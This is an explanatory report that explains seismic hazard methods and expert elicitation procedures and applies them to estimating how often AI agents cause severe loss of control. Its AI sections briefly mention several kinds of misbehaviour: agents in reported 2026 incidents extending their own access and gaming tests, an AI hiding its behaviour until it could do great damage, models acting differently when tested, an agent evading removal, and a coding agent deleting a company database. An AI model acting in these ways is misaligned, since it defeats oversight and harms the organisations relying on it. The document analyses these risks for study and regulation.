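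In quiet regions, seismologists can pool the largest earthquakes from geologically similar regions around the world to make up for the short record in any one of them. Deciding which regions are similar is difficult. Wheeler (2016) reports in *Maximum magnitude (Mmax) in the central and eastern United States* that some large Southeast Asian earthquakes were dropped from the comparison group for the eastern United States when researchers found that the crust where they occurred was actively deforming. The 2014 US model's maximum magnitudes for the eastern United States averaged 7.0 in the old continental interior and 7.4 in rifts and along the continental margin.

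An analyst can also use the pooled figures as a Bayesian prior and update it with the local record. Any maximum below the largest local earthquake gets zero probability. Above that, the update depends on how many earthquakes the region has had. Bommer and Verdon show a region whose largest recorded earthquake was magnitude 5.3. If b is 1 and the region has had two earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or above, the record is 71 percent as likely under a maximum of 7 as under a maximum of 5.3. With ten such earthquakes, the figure falls to 18 percent, because a region capable of magnitude 7 would probably have produced an earthquake above 5.3 by then.

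None of these methods is dependable alone. *Methods of Mmax Estimation East of the Rocky Mountains* (Wheeler, 2009) found that five methods in use gave results that conflicted with the prehistoric evidence. *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing* (Zöller and Holschneider, 2016) concluded that earthquake records hardly constrain the maximum unless they are long and include several earthquakes close to it. The USGS, the US government's geological agency, says the lack of consensus raises the cost of designing and building nuclear reactors.

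The exact maximum magnitude often makes little difference. Raising it from 6.8 to 7.2 adds only very rare earthquakes. They do not shake a site much harder than slightly smaller ones do, because shaking levels off at high magnitudes, and they have few chances to produce an unusually strong reading. The maximum matters much more if it might be only slightly above a small earthquake already on record. Near Fox Creek in Alberta, the largest earthquake caused by fracking had a magnitude of 4.4. In a hazard study of the area, raising the maximum from 5 to 7 increased the shaking expected once in 10,000 years about tenfold.

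The estimated maximum can also influence decisions by itself. The British government halted fracking in 2019 after a magnitude 2.9 earthquake in Lancashire. The British Geological Survey had given the regulator a maximum of 6.5, taken from a European model of natural earthquakes. Bommer and Verdon, who have both consulted for oil and gas companies and for governments, argue that officials mistake such a number for a prediction. Their complaint seems fair. A 10 percent weight on a maximum of 6.5 means the assessors see a 10 percent chance that 6.5 is the true maximum, and the yearly chance of an earthquake that large could still be tiny.

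### Yucca Mountain

The US government chose Yucca Mountain as the site for its most radioactive waste. Several dozen specialists spent three years on a hazard study, finished in 1998, that concentrated on earthquake shaking with an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000. The project later needed estimates for much rarer shaking, with annual frequencies as low as 1 in 100 million, or a 1 in 10,000 chance over the repository's 10,000-year lifetime. Analysts extended the hazard curves to those frequencies and got results that alarmed almost everyone.

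*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports that, for shaking with a one in a million chance per year, the average estimates were a peak acceleration of 3 g and a peak ground speed of 3 meters per second. For a one in 100 million chance per year, they were 11 g and 13 meters per second. One of the highest ground speeds ever recorded, in the Taiwan earthquake, was 2.6 meters per second. Most qualified seismologists thought the largest estimates were physically impossible.

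The scatter in the ground-motion models was one reason. Large earthquakes on the nearby faults happen roughly once in 100,000 years, so the level of shaking exceeded once in a million years is exceeded in only one in ten of those earthquakes. The level exceeded once in 100 million years is exceeded in one in a thousand. The models describe the scatter with a normal distribution, which never reaches zero, so they give stronger shaking at every lower frequency, with no upper limit.

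An earlier account, *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006), gives another reason. Late in the study, one of the seven ground-motion experts widened his uncertainty because he thought all the models might be wrong and suspected that they predicted too much shaking. He widened his range equally in both directions, although his second concern justified only lower values. The high values raised the average, and at an annual probability of one in a million, this expert accounted for about half of the total acceleration hazard.

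Participants at the same workshop heard that cutting off the scatter at three standard deviations would hardly change the result at 1 in 100 million a year. Strasser and colleagues found the opposite for a hypothetical site 25 km from its earthquake source, where the choice of cutoff made almost no difference at 1 in 10,000 a year but controlled the result at 1 in 10 million and below. They note that the cutoff may matter less at sites nearer the source, such as Yucca Mountain. The wide range of opinion in the Yucca Mountain study about the average shaking and the size of the scatter also contributed to the extreme values.

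The Department of Energy then paid for a five-year, $5 million search for physical limits. In *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) calculated how fast the ground would move if waves from every part of a rupturing fault reinforced one another at the repository as strongly as physics allows. The maximum was 5.8 meters per second if the rock stayed elastic and 3.6 if it yielded, both well below 13 meters per second.

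Small cavities in the mountain's rock have survived undamaged for about 12 million years, so the 2013 report concludes that the ground speed there has probably never reached 1 to 2 meters per second. If the 1998 average had been right, the ground speed should have reached 3 meters per second about 12 times in that period. Precariously balanced rocks on the surface suggested that the estimates were also too high for more common shaking.

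The investigators refused to cut off the scatter at two or three standard deviations because they knew of no analysis that justified it. Past experience is a poor guide to the upper limit. Strasser and colleagues recount that an early proposal put the highest possible peak acceleration at 0.5 g, and that later proposals rose as stronger shaking was recorded. A useful limit has to be based on something that would prevent a larger event, such as the strength of rock.

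### Whether small AI incidents predict large ones

An analyst of AI failures can use the same formula. The sources would be kinds of deployment, such as coding agents with access to company networks. The analyst could replace magnitude with how far a failure spreads, and the ground-motion model with the range of damage to expect from a failure of that extent. The formula only combines these estimates, and the difficulty is finding numbers to put into it.

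Counts of precursors are the obvious starting point because they can provide an estimate of νᵢ, the yearly number of small failures, if developers search their logs and disclose what they find. Following Cornell's treatment of the silent fault, the estimate for a developer that has reported no incidents should start with the rate of similar developers, especially since Anthropic found its incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

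Estimating the frequency of severe loss of control from precursor counts also requires a value for b. Suppose AI agents cause 10 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million. A cost of $1 billion is three powers of ten higher, just as magnitude 6 is three steps above magnitude 3. If b were 1, severe loss of control would therefore occur on average once in 100 years. If b were 0.5, it would occur about once in three years, and if b were 2, once in 100,000 years. b is near 1 in long earthquake catalogs, but nobody has measured it for AI incidents, and few of the 2026 incidents have a published cost.

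There is a reasonable case that some such relationship exists. The sizes of wars, blackouts and data breaches follow a roughly similar pattern over part of their range, and AI incidents have features that could produce one too. The damage from a rogue agent depends on how many systems it reaches, how long it runs before anyone notices, and how much each system is worth. Because these factors multiply, total damage spreads over many powers of ten, so moderate incidents would provide some information about extreme ones. But if there are many independent factors, the line on the graph bends downward, and extending its early slope would overestimate the largest losses.

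Counting small incidents could also lead to an underestimate of the risk of large ones. The agents behind the 2026 break-ins were trying to pass tests and left plenty of traces. An AI system that hid its behavior until it could do great damage would leave few small incidents to count, much as a fault with a characteristic earthquake can look quiet. And if developers fix the causes of small incidents but miss a rarer flaw, the count will fall while the danger of a billion-dollar failure stays the same.

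No known law links the frequency of small AI incidents to that of large ones, and the objections to extrapolating differ on whether the estimate would be too high or too low. Counting precursors can show that a particular mechanism is real and whether it is becoming more common. Using an assumed b to convert that count into a frequency for billion-dollar failures would wrongly suggest that the frequency had been measured.

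### Laboratory failures and other machines

Researchers can also provoke failures in laboratory tests to estimate how often a model takes a harmful action once it is in a tempting situation. Anthropic's re-creation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident produced such estimates for three models. Testers can repeat the situation with and without a safeguard to measure how much the safeguard helps. Seismologists can't rerun an earthquake, so AI developers have better data in this respect.

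Laboratory tests cannot show how often such situations arise in ordinary use, or how much damage would follow. Suppose they arise 100 times a year across the industry and a model takes the harmful action 30 percent of the time. If 1 in 1,000 of those actions led to a billion-dollar loss, the expected number of such losses would be 0.03 a year. If the share were 1 in a million, it would be 0.00003. The tests provide only the 30 percent figure, and even that may be wrong if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

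Failures of other automated systems can help estimate the damage an AI failure could cause. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the largest US companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion. One mistake in widely used software can therefore cause losses above the $1 billion threshold, even if people quickly stop it from spreading.

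Ordinary software failures are useful evidence of how losses spread through connected systems. They are much weaker evidence of how often AI agents would start such a failure, or of how hard it would be to stop, since an AI agent, unlike a faulty update, might try to evade the people removing it. Using ordinary software failures to estimate AI failures, as seismologists use records from similar regions, would probably understate how long an AI failure could last.

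### A ceiling on the damage

What an AI agent can reach limits the damage it can do, roughly as the length of a fault limits the size of an earthquake. A developer could estimate that limit by adding up the money an agent can spend, the data it can delete and the machines it can control. The estimate would hold only if the agent could not extend its own access, and OpenAI's agents extended theirs in July 2026. An analyst who had counted only the systems inside the agents' test environment would have underestimated their reach, just as a seismologist can underestimate an earthquake by assuming that the rupture will stop at the end of one fault segment.

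Bommer and Verdon call an earthquake caused by industry *driven* if most of its energy comes from the industrial operation, and *triggered* if the operation releases energy already stored in a fault. The amount of fluid a company pumps underground can limit the size of a driven earthquake, but the size of a triggered one depends on the fault. Similarly, the damage from an agent that deletes its user's files depends on those files. If the agent puts a harmful change into software that thousands of companies use, the potential damage depends on those companies, and knowing the limit on the agent's own budget does little to help estimate it.

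How much the ceiling matters depends on what the requirement limits. Suppose the frequency of AI losses follows a straight line with b equal to 1. A ceiling of $100 billion would lower the frequency of losses above $1 billion by 1 percent, and a ceiling of $10 billion would lower it by about 10 percent. The effect would be large only if the ceiling were close to the $1 billion threshold. A ceiling of $2 billion, for example, would halve the frequency. A regulator that limits how often severe loss of control may happen can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the largest possible loss.

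A regulator that limits the expected loss in dollars cannot ignore the size of the largest possible loss. Dollar losses may keep growing with the size of the event, unlike shaking, which levels off in the largest earthquakes. If the power-law exponent b were 0.5, raising the maximum loss from $100 billion to $10 trillion would multiply the expected yearly loss by about ten, while the frequency of losses above $1 billion would rise by only a tenth.

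### A rate that changes

Cornell's calculation assumes that each source produces earthquakes at a steady average rate. He knew this was a simplification and showed how to let the rate vary over time. If the rate at time t is ν(t), the chance of at least one event in a period is 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is the total of ν(t) over the period. The formula is easy to use, but the analyst has to supply ν(t).

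Suppose severe loss of control has an annual frequency of 0.01 today. If that frequency stays the same, the chance of at least one event in the next five years is about 5 percent. If it doubles every year as agents become more capable and more numerous, the chance is 36 percent. If better training and safeguards halve it every year, the chance is 1.4 percent. All three forecasts start from the same rate, and a year or two of data on small incidents might not show which is right, especially if companies are also getting better at finding incidents.

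Industrial earthquakes are a closer match for this problem than natural ones because people control the cause. Operators who inject fluid underground often use a traffic-light system, under which they slow down or stop when small earthquakes pass a set size. Forecasts made before injection begins are often poor, but Bommer and Verdon say they can become much more reliable once analysts can study the site's own earthquakes. The earthquakes sometimes grow larger after pumping stops, so the threshold has to be set below the size operators want to avoid. AI developers can also slow down or stop, and they can study new incidents from each model. But an agent may do its damage in hours, and a growing count of small incidents is a useful warning only if it comes before a large one.

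## Running an expert elicitation

Records and laboratory tests cannot supply every number in a hazard calculation. For AI, nobody has measured how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger, or how often one agent's harmful action would grow into a billion-dollar loss. A regulator that needs these numbers has to ask specialists, and how it asks can change the answer more than tenfold. The US nuclear industry learned this in the 1980s, and that experience led to the procedure earthquake engineers now use for *expert elicitation*, the formal collection and combination of specialists' probabilities.

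### Two studies of the same reactors

The US Geological Survey had warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, ran its own study of most of the same sites.

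Both studies appeared in 1989. According to a 1997 review by the National Research Council, they ranked the sites in about the same order. Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but the two studies' medians were much closer.

Livermore and EPRI had questioned their experts in different ways. NRC recounts that Livermore sent questionnaires and followed up by letter, by phone and in individual meetings. It kept its experts anonymous, held no workshops for them and did not encourage them to discuss their answers with one another. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into teams, each with a geologist, a seismologist and a geophysicist. It gave every team the same database and held workshops. Its project staff handled the ground-motion models themselves.

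Two features of the Livermore inputs caused much of the problem. First, one of the five ground-motion experts gave estimates far outside the range of the other four, which strongly affected the mean. Second, experts gave their uncertainty about the constants a and b in the Gutenberg–Richter law, log₁₀ N = a − bM, but the calculation did not link the two.

A region with 10 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or above shows why the link between a and b matters. If b is 0.8, a must be 3.4 to match the record, and if b is 1.2, a must be 4.6. The first pair of values gives an earthquake of magnitude 6 or above once in 25 years, and the second once in 400 years. A computer that draws a and b separately will sometimes combine the higher a with the lower b. The formula then gives an earthquake of magnitude 6 or above about every 19 months. It also gives 158 a year of magnitude 3 or above, which is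 16 times the number on record. This result goes into the average even though no expert believes it.

Livermore's researchers eventually traced the gap between the studies to how they had obtained the experts' inputs. Correcting for this reduced the differences to small factors, which the National Research Council considered satisfactory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is less satisfied, pointing out that Livermore's means remained systematically higher at annual frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a reactor's seismic risk.

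In 1993, NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The members at first expected to decide between the two studies, but they chose to write a better procedure instead. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that differences between such studies came mostly from procedure, not from earth science.

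### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose one expert puts the annual frequency of severe loss of control at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic average is about 1 in 200. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is 1 in 10,000. The choice of averaging rule therefore changes the result by a factor of 50.

Each rule suits a different assumption about the experts. If one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic average, or *linear pool*, gives the correct overall frequency. The geometric average, the simplest form of the *logarithmic pool*, makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same number and each estimate is off by some factor, as likely to be too high as too low.

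The rules also have opposite weaknesses. If the second expert switched from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic average would stay at 1 in 200, so it barely reflects how confident the less worried expert is. The geometric average would fall to about 1 in 316,000, and an expert who answered zero would bring it to zero whatever the others answered.

The difference is larger for a panel shaped like Livermore's. If four experts say 1 in a million and the fifth says 1 in 100, the arithmetic average is 1 in 500, the geometric average is about 1 in 160,000 and the median is 1 in a million. The arithmetic average is almost exactly the fifth expert's estimate divided by five. Reporting it could be right, because lone dissenters are sometimes correct and ignoring a real danger can do great harm. But the whole result then depends on how good the dissenter's reasons are, and nobody can examine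 those reasons in a questionnaire.

### Levels, roles and workshops

The SSHAC process replaces the questionnaire with a long, structured argument. Budnitz and colleagues defined four levels of study, which differ in how many people take part and how closely they interact:

| Level | What the assessors do | Where analysts have used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review the literature and judge the competing models themselves | Ordinary buildings; first screening of several sites |
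| 2 | Also contact the people behind the data and models | Toll bridges around San Francisco Bay |
| 3 | Also bring those people together in workshops | US reactors, after the 2011 Fukushima disaster |
| 4 | Work as several independent evaluators or teams, whose models a facilitator combines | Yucca Mountain; four Swiss nuclear plants |

The right level depends on how much the issue affects the hazard, how complex and disputed it is, and practical matters such as the budget and public concern. The level can also vary within a study. Budnitz and colleagues imagine a bridge in Illinois for which a Level 1 study would normally be enough. If it were the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest, and federal money depended on settling a dispute about prehistoric earthquakes, engineers could study that dispute at Level 3 and everything else at Level 1.

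According to NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3, and Levels 3 and 4 give regulators about the same assurance. An AI developer screening a minor product could reasonably stop at Level 1 or 2. A binding limit on severe loss of control would warrant Level 3 or 4, because there is little evidence, specialists disagree and the requirement would be expensive.

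Participants have separate roles, and confusion about them caused much of the trouble in earlier studies. A *resource expert* knows a particular dataset or method and explains it. A *proponent expert* argues for a model, often their own. An *evaluator* listens to both, challenges them and judges how credible each position is. An *integrator* turns those judgments into a set of weighted models for the calculation. In a Level 3 study, one team both evaluates and integrates.

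A *participatory peer review panel* follows the study from the beginning, so it can point out mistakes while the team can still fix them. Budnitz and colleagues admit that reviewers lose some independence this way. The panel checks whether the team considered the full range of data and models, justified its choices and followed the procedure, but its members do not have to agree with the resulting model. At the end, they report in a letter whether the study met the standard.

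These roles would be useful in AI, where the people with the most knowledge often work for the companies being assessed. An OpenAI engineer who read the logs of the July incident would be an excellent resource expert. A researcher who thinks that small incidents predict large ones could argue for that view as a proponent. Neither should decide how much weight the argument gets. The NRC does not automatically disqualify people with possible conflicts of interest, but it recommends recording the conflicts and not letting one organization dominate the evaluating team.

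Level 3 and 4 studies hold at least three workshops. At the first, the team and its resource experts identify the issues that matter most to the hazard and the data that bear on them. At the second, proponents of rival models debate and the evaluators question them. The team then builds a preliminary model, and analysts use it to calculate the hazard and test which assumptions affect the result. At the third, the team defends the model against challenges from the review panel and others. After that workshop, the team revises the model and runs the final calculation.

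*Evaluation* deliberately comes before *integration*, so the team looks at everything the field has proposed before it decides what to keep and whether to build something new. The team may reject a published model if it explains why. NRC warns against keeping an indefensible model at a tiny weight to look inclusive, because this makes the calculation more complex and can affect the result in unforeseen ways. This matters most for rare events, as the averages above show. A 1 percent weight on a frequency of 1 in 100 adds 1 in 10,000 to the mean, about 100 times as much as a 99 percent weight on 1 in a million.

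*Documentation* has to be complete enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. It covers the data and models the team considered, including the ones it rejected, and the reasons for each weight. For AI, this would conflict with commercial secrecy, because developers often withhold details of incidents and safeguards. An evaluation that uses those details might be open only to the regulator and the review panel.

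### Speaking for more than oneself

Budnitz and colleagues asked evaluators for their own judgments, as in an ordinary survey, and also asked them to describe the range of views that the whole informed technical community would hold if all its members had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. In a Level 4 study, the facilitator asks each evaluator for a personal judgment first and then for an estimate of the community's range of views.

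An elicitation should represent the views of the whole field, partly because a public decision should not depend on who happened to be on the panel. This aim also gives the facilitator a fair way to treat outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that the strongest category of shaking on the intensity scale could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view 20 percent. But the expert might readily agree that only one specialist in a hundred would share it. A weight of 1 percent would then represent the field better, and nobody would have to declare the expert wrong.

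Lowering an outlier's weight may not be enough. If the outlier in the earlier panel of five got a weight of 1 percent and the other four shared the rest, the mean would fall from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 10,000, but the outlier would still account for 99 percent of it.

Experts also agree more easily when asked about the community's view. At the committee's trial workshops, ground-motion specialists disagreed about which model they would use if limited to one, but gave very similar answers when the facilitators asked them to divide weight among all the models. People who would never concede that a rival is right can often agree on how seriously others should take the rival. Many disagreements also disappeared once the experts realized they had been making different assumptions.

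The aim at Level 4 is to weight the experts equally, but Budnitz and colleagues require that the experts be equally credible, depend on one another's data and models to the same degree, and together be a fair sample of the field. Livermore and others had used equal weights without checking these conditions. When fixed weights of any kind seem artificial, the facilitator may draw a combined curve by judgment. For example, if two experts differ only about whether one piece of evidence is relevant, the facilitator might conclude that it matters for moderate values but not for very low ones.

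### What reviewers and later users found

The National Research Council liked the facilitator's role and thought that careful selection and well-run discussion would improve hazard studies. However, it doubted the central claim that a small group of experts can determine what a whole technical community believes, and it knew of no objective way to test this. It also thought some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment may be at least as valid as using a formula. The full procedure was so expensive and demanding that the Council expected sponsors to use it only for major critical facilities.

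*Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reports that after twelve years of practice, users still had no agreed measure of whether a study had captured the community's views. NRC's 2018 guidance refers instead to capturing the center, body and range of *technically defensible interpretations*, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its limits. This is an improvement because evaluators can defend an interpretation, whereas they had no way to poll a hypothetical community. NRC concedes that there is no quantitative test for this either. Confidence in the result comes from the quality of the process and the reviewers' endorsement.

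The Yucca Mountain study shows that a careful process does not guarantee plausible results. Its organizers followed the SSHAC approach at Level 4 while the committee was still drafting it, and the study had multiple workshops, field trips and 15 years of local data. But when analysts extended the results to annual frequencies as low as 1 in 100 million, the results implied ground motions that most seismologists thought impossible. Facilitators can reduce this risk by showing experts the results at every frequency the final decision will use.

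Hanks and colleagues also found that leading researchers sometimes knew surprisingly little about other people's models, or about which inputs matter in the final calculation. They consider interaction between experts the most important part of the process, while conventional elicitation tries to keep experts independent. But experts who have spent years in the same workshops no longer provide separate evidence. If five evaluators agree after hearing the same presentation, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had agreed beforehand.

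Time would be the greatest obstacle to expert elicitation for AI. The Yucca Mountain earthquake study, with 25 evaluators, and the Swiss PEGASOS study, with 21, each took four years. Anthropic and OpenAI would replace their models several times before such a study finished. In the late 1990s, the Yucca Mountain project ran five faster elicitations, on topics such as groundwater flow and the corrosion of waste containers, each in about a year. It used panels of only four or five experts, scheduled the workshops close together and restricted the questions to those the safety assessment needed.

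Even a year is a long time to spend on a question about one AI model. A standing panel could use its workshops for topics that change slowly, such as how losses spread through shared software, and revisit a short list of questions about model behavior with each release. Nobody has shown that this works, but the panel would not have to start over every few months.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Other procedures are cheaper, and they differ mainly in when the experts may talk to each other. The oldest is *Delphi*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. They never meet, so nobody can sway the others through seniority or persistence.

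In an early application of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The answers first ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody knows whether the group had moved closer to the truth. Experts may revise their answers because they have learned something or because they dislike being far from the median. It is hard to tell which when a Delphi summary leaves out their reasons.

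The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed *SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to help experts agree on a probability distribution through face-to-face discussion. The experts read a shared file of evidence and privately write down the lowest and highest values they find plausible, then a median and quartiles, the values that divide their probability into four equal parts. The facilitator shows everyone's judgments, and the group discusses the differences. Finally, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. As with SSHAC's community distribution, they can accept this common answer without giving up their own.

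The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines parts of both. Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them, often online, to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. Each then gives a second answer in private. The organizers combine the second answers mathematically, usually with equal weights, so the group does not have to agree.

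IDEA is probably the most practical of the three for an AI regulator with a few weeks. It records private estimates before and after the discussion, which show whether people changed their minds and in which direction. It lacks SSHAC's months of evaluation and standing review panel, so the result would carry less authority in a dispute. SHELF suits a few very important quantities, because agreeing on each distribution takes time.

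### Scoring the experts

Unlike these methods, Roger Cooke's *classical model*, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), routinely checks how well experts state probabilities. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer *seed questions* from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The analyst then computes two scores.

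The *calibration score* measures whether the stated probabilities match the facts. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5 percent of true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45 percent between it and the median, 45 percent between the median and the highest value, and 5 percent above. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. The mismatch is

I(s, p) = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

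If the expert is well calibrated, 2*n* times this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of seed questions. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 questions, an expert scores 1 if one true value falls below the range, nine fall in each middle interval and one falls above. If the counts are instead four, six, six and four, the score is about 0.006. The same proportions over 10 questions would give a score of about 0.10, because a shorter test provides less evidence of poor calibration.

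The *information score* is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the range that the panel considers possible, using the same kind of formula. If the panel's range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23.

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores and weights the experts in proportion to the results, dropping anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. If the expert with narrow ranges has the calibration score of 0.006 and the one with wide ranges has a perfect 1, the second gets about 97 percent of the weight even without a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ by a factor of only a few, so an expert who is often wrong can rarely make up the lost weight by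 giving narrow ranges.

The weights have to be tested on questions that were not used to set them. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies. They set the weights from 80 percent of each study's seed questions, used them to predict the answers to the remaining 20 percent, and repeated this for every such split. On the combined score, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

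In the detailed results, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores on the held-out questions were only about three-quarters as high. Weighting the experts by performance therefore produced much narrower but somewhat less reliable ranges. That may suit a business choosing between investments, but a safety regulator might object, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the outcome the regulator is trying to prevent.

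Roger Clemen raised the main statistical objection to performance weights in 2008. He left out the seed questions one at a time in 14 studies and found no significant advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against them, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises the expert's weight just when the method has to predict that question. The dispute is partly why the later tests held out larger groups of questions. Other critics doubt that a handful of seed questions can measure anyone's skill, and supporters of equal weights point out that such weights are simple and hard to manipulate.

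Choosing seed questions is the harder problem for severe loss of control. An analyst could ask AI specialists how many unauthorized internet connections a developer will find in its next quarter's logs, or how often a new model will attempt a prohibited action in a given test. The answers would arrive within months and show which specialists give ranges that are far too narrow. They would show much less about who can estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened. Seed questions would still be worth including, if only so that the panel sees its scores before answering the main questions.

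### How elicitations fail

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. In a hazard study, signs of anchoring are estimates that cluster around a figure somebody circulated at the start, or that hardly move after important new data arrive.

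NRC recommends presenting early results only relative to a base case, so that experts can see which assumptions matter without learning the actual level of shaking. It also advises teams not to write up preliminary models in detail, because people become reluctant to change what they have worked hard to document. Design limits can also bias estimates. If a company has already bought a standard reactor design, assessors may lean toward a hazard the design can withstand. AI specialists who know which estimate would trigger a pause in training would face similar pressure, even if they didn't notice it.

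*Overconfidence* leads experts to give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, but about four in ten true values fell outside. After the students saw their results and were strongly warned to widen their ranges, the misses fell by only about half. NRC therefore seems optimistic in saying that the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of their biases. Seed questions measure overconfidence directly. If there are none, a facilitator can ask each expert to imagine that the true value lies outside their range and to explain how that happened. An expert who can readily explain it should probably widen the range.

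A *dominant voice* can make a panel's estimates reflect one person's opinion. When this happens, answers converge after discussion on the view of the most senior or most persistent member, but the experts' written reasons stay the same. This shift is detectable only if the experts recorded private estimates before the discussion. It helps to collect the second answers anonymously and have the facilitator ask the quietest members to speak first.

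A *panel chosen to agree* is harder to notice because its meetings go well. Its members' private estimates are close together from the start even though the published literature is widely divided, and the members tend to share an employer, a method or a former supervisor. In AI, a panel drawn only from developers' safety teams, or only from organizations that campaign about catastrophic risk, could have this problem. Averaging the estimates cannot correct a biased selection, and adding people from the same circle makes the result look more certain than it is. Budnitz and colleagues recommend an open nomination process that draws on the literature, professional societies and government bodies.

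*Evaluators who acted as advocates* were a recurring problem in the early earthquake studies. Such an evaluator usually gives all the weight to one model, often their own, and cannot describe the best argument for any other. Facilitators can test for this by asking evaluators to explain a rival's reasoning to the rival's satisfaction. Some experts never manage to stop advocating, and the facilitator may have to remove them or call them as proponents instead. Budnitz and colleagues advise agreeing on the grounds for removal with the panel in advance, because a facilitator who dismisses an expert after seeing their numbers may be choosing the answer.

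## What happens when experts are asked about AI risk

AI researchers have been answering surveys about catastrophe for about a decade. No expert elicitation published in 2026 appears to have asked specifically about loss of control, so a regulator has to rely on answers to related questions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covered the subject, but it reviewed experiments instead of questioning experts. It examined whether published tests measure what they are meant to measure and whether their results apply outside the laboratory. It rated loss of control as weakly plausible, and attributed the low rating to immature tests, not to evidence that the risk is small.

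### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

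The item closest to loss of control was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. On average, the experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions and 9 percent with them. If such catastrophes occur independently and at a steady rate, this means about one every 27 years without new precautions and one every 53 years with them. The averages for a related item, AI with dangerous capabilities, were 21.5 and 12 percent, but that item includes harm by people who misuse AI.

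None of these figures is the frequency of severe loss of control, because an AI system can pursue the wrong goal and do harm while people can still switch it off. The study's dollar scale doesn't fit either, because a loss of $1 billion falls in the middle of its fourth level ($100 million to $10 billion), and no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

The experts' written comments show that they had different events in mind. One described a coding agent deleting part of a company's database and imagined the same thing happening to a government's air passenger records. Another expected that by 2030 AI agents would handle engineering tasks that take a person a week or two and that they could use that ability for sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure. A third thought that AI tools could not yet form goals of their own.

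The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a study, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, and nobody asked the panel for a combined figure, but some experts might have lowered their answers if they had seen one.

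### A standing panel

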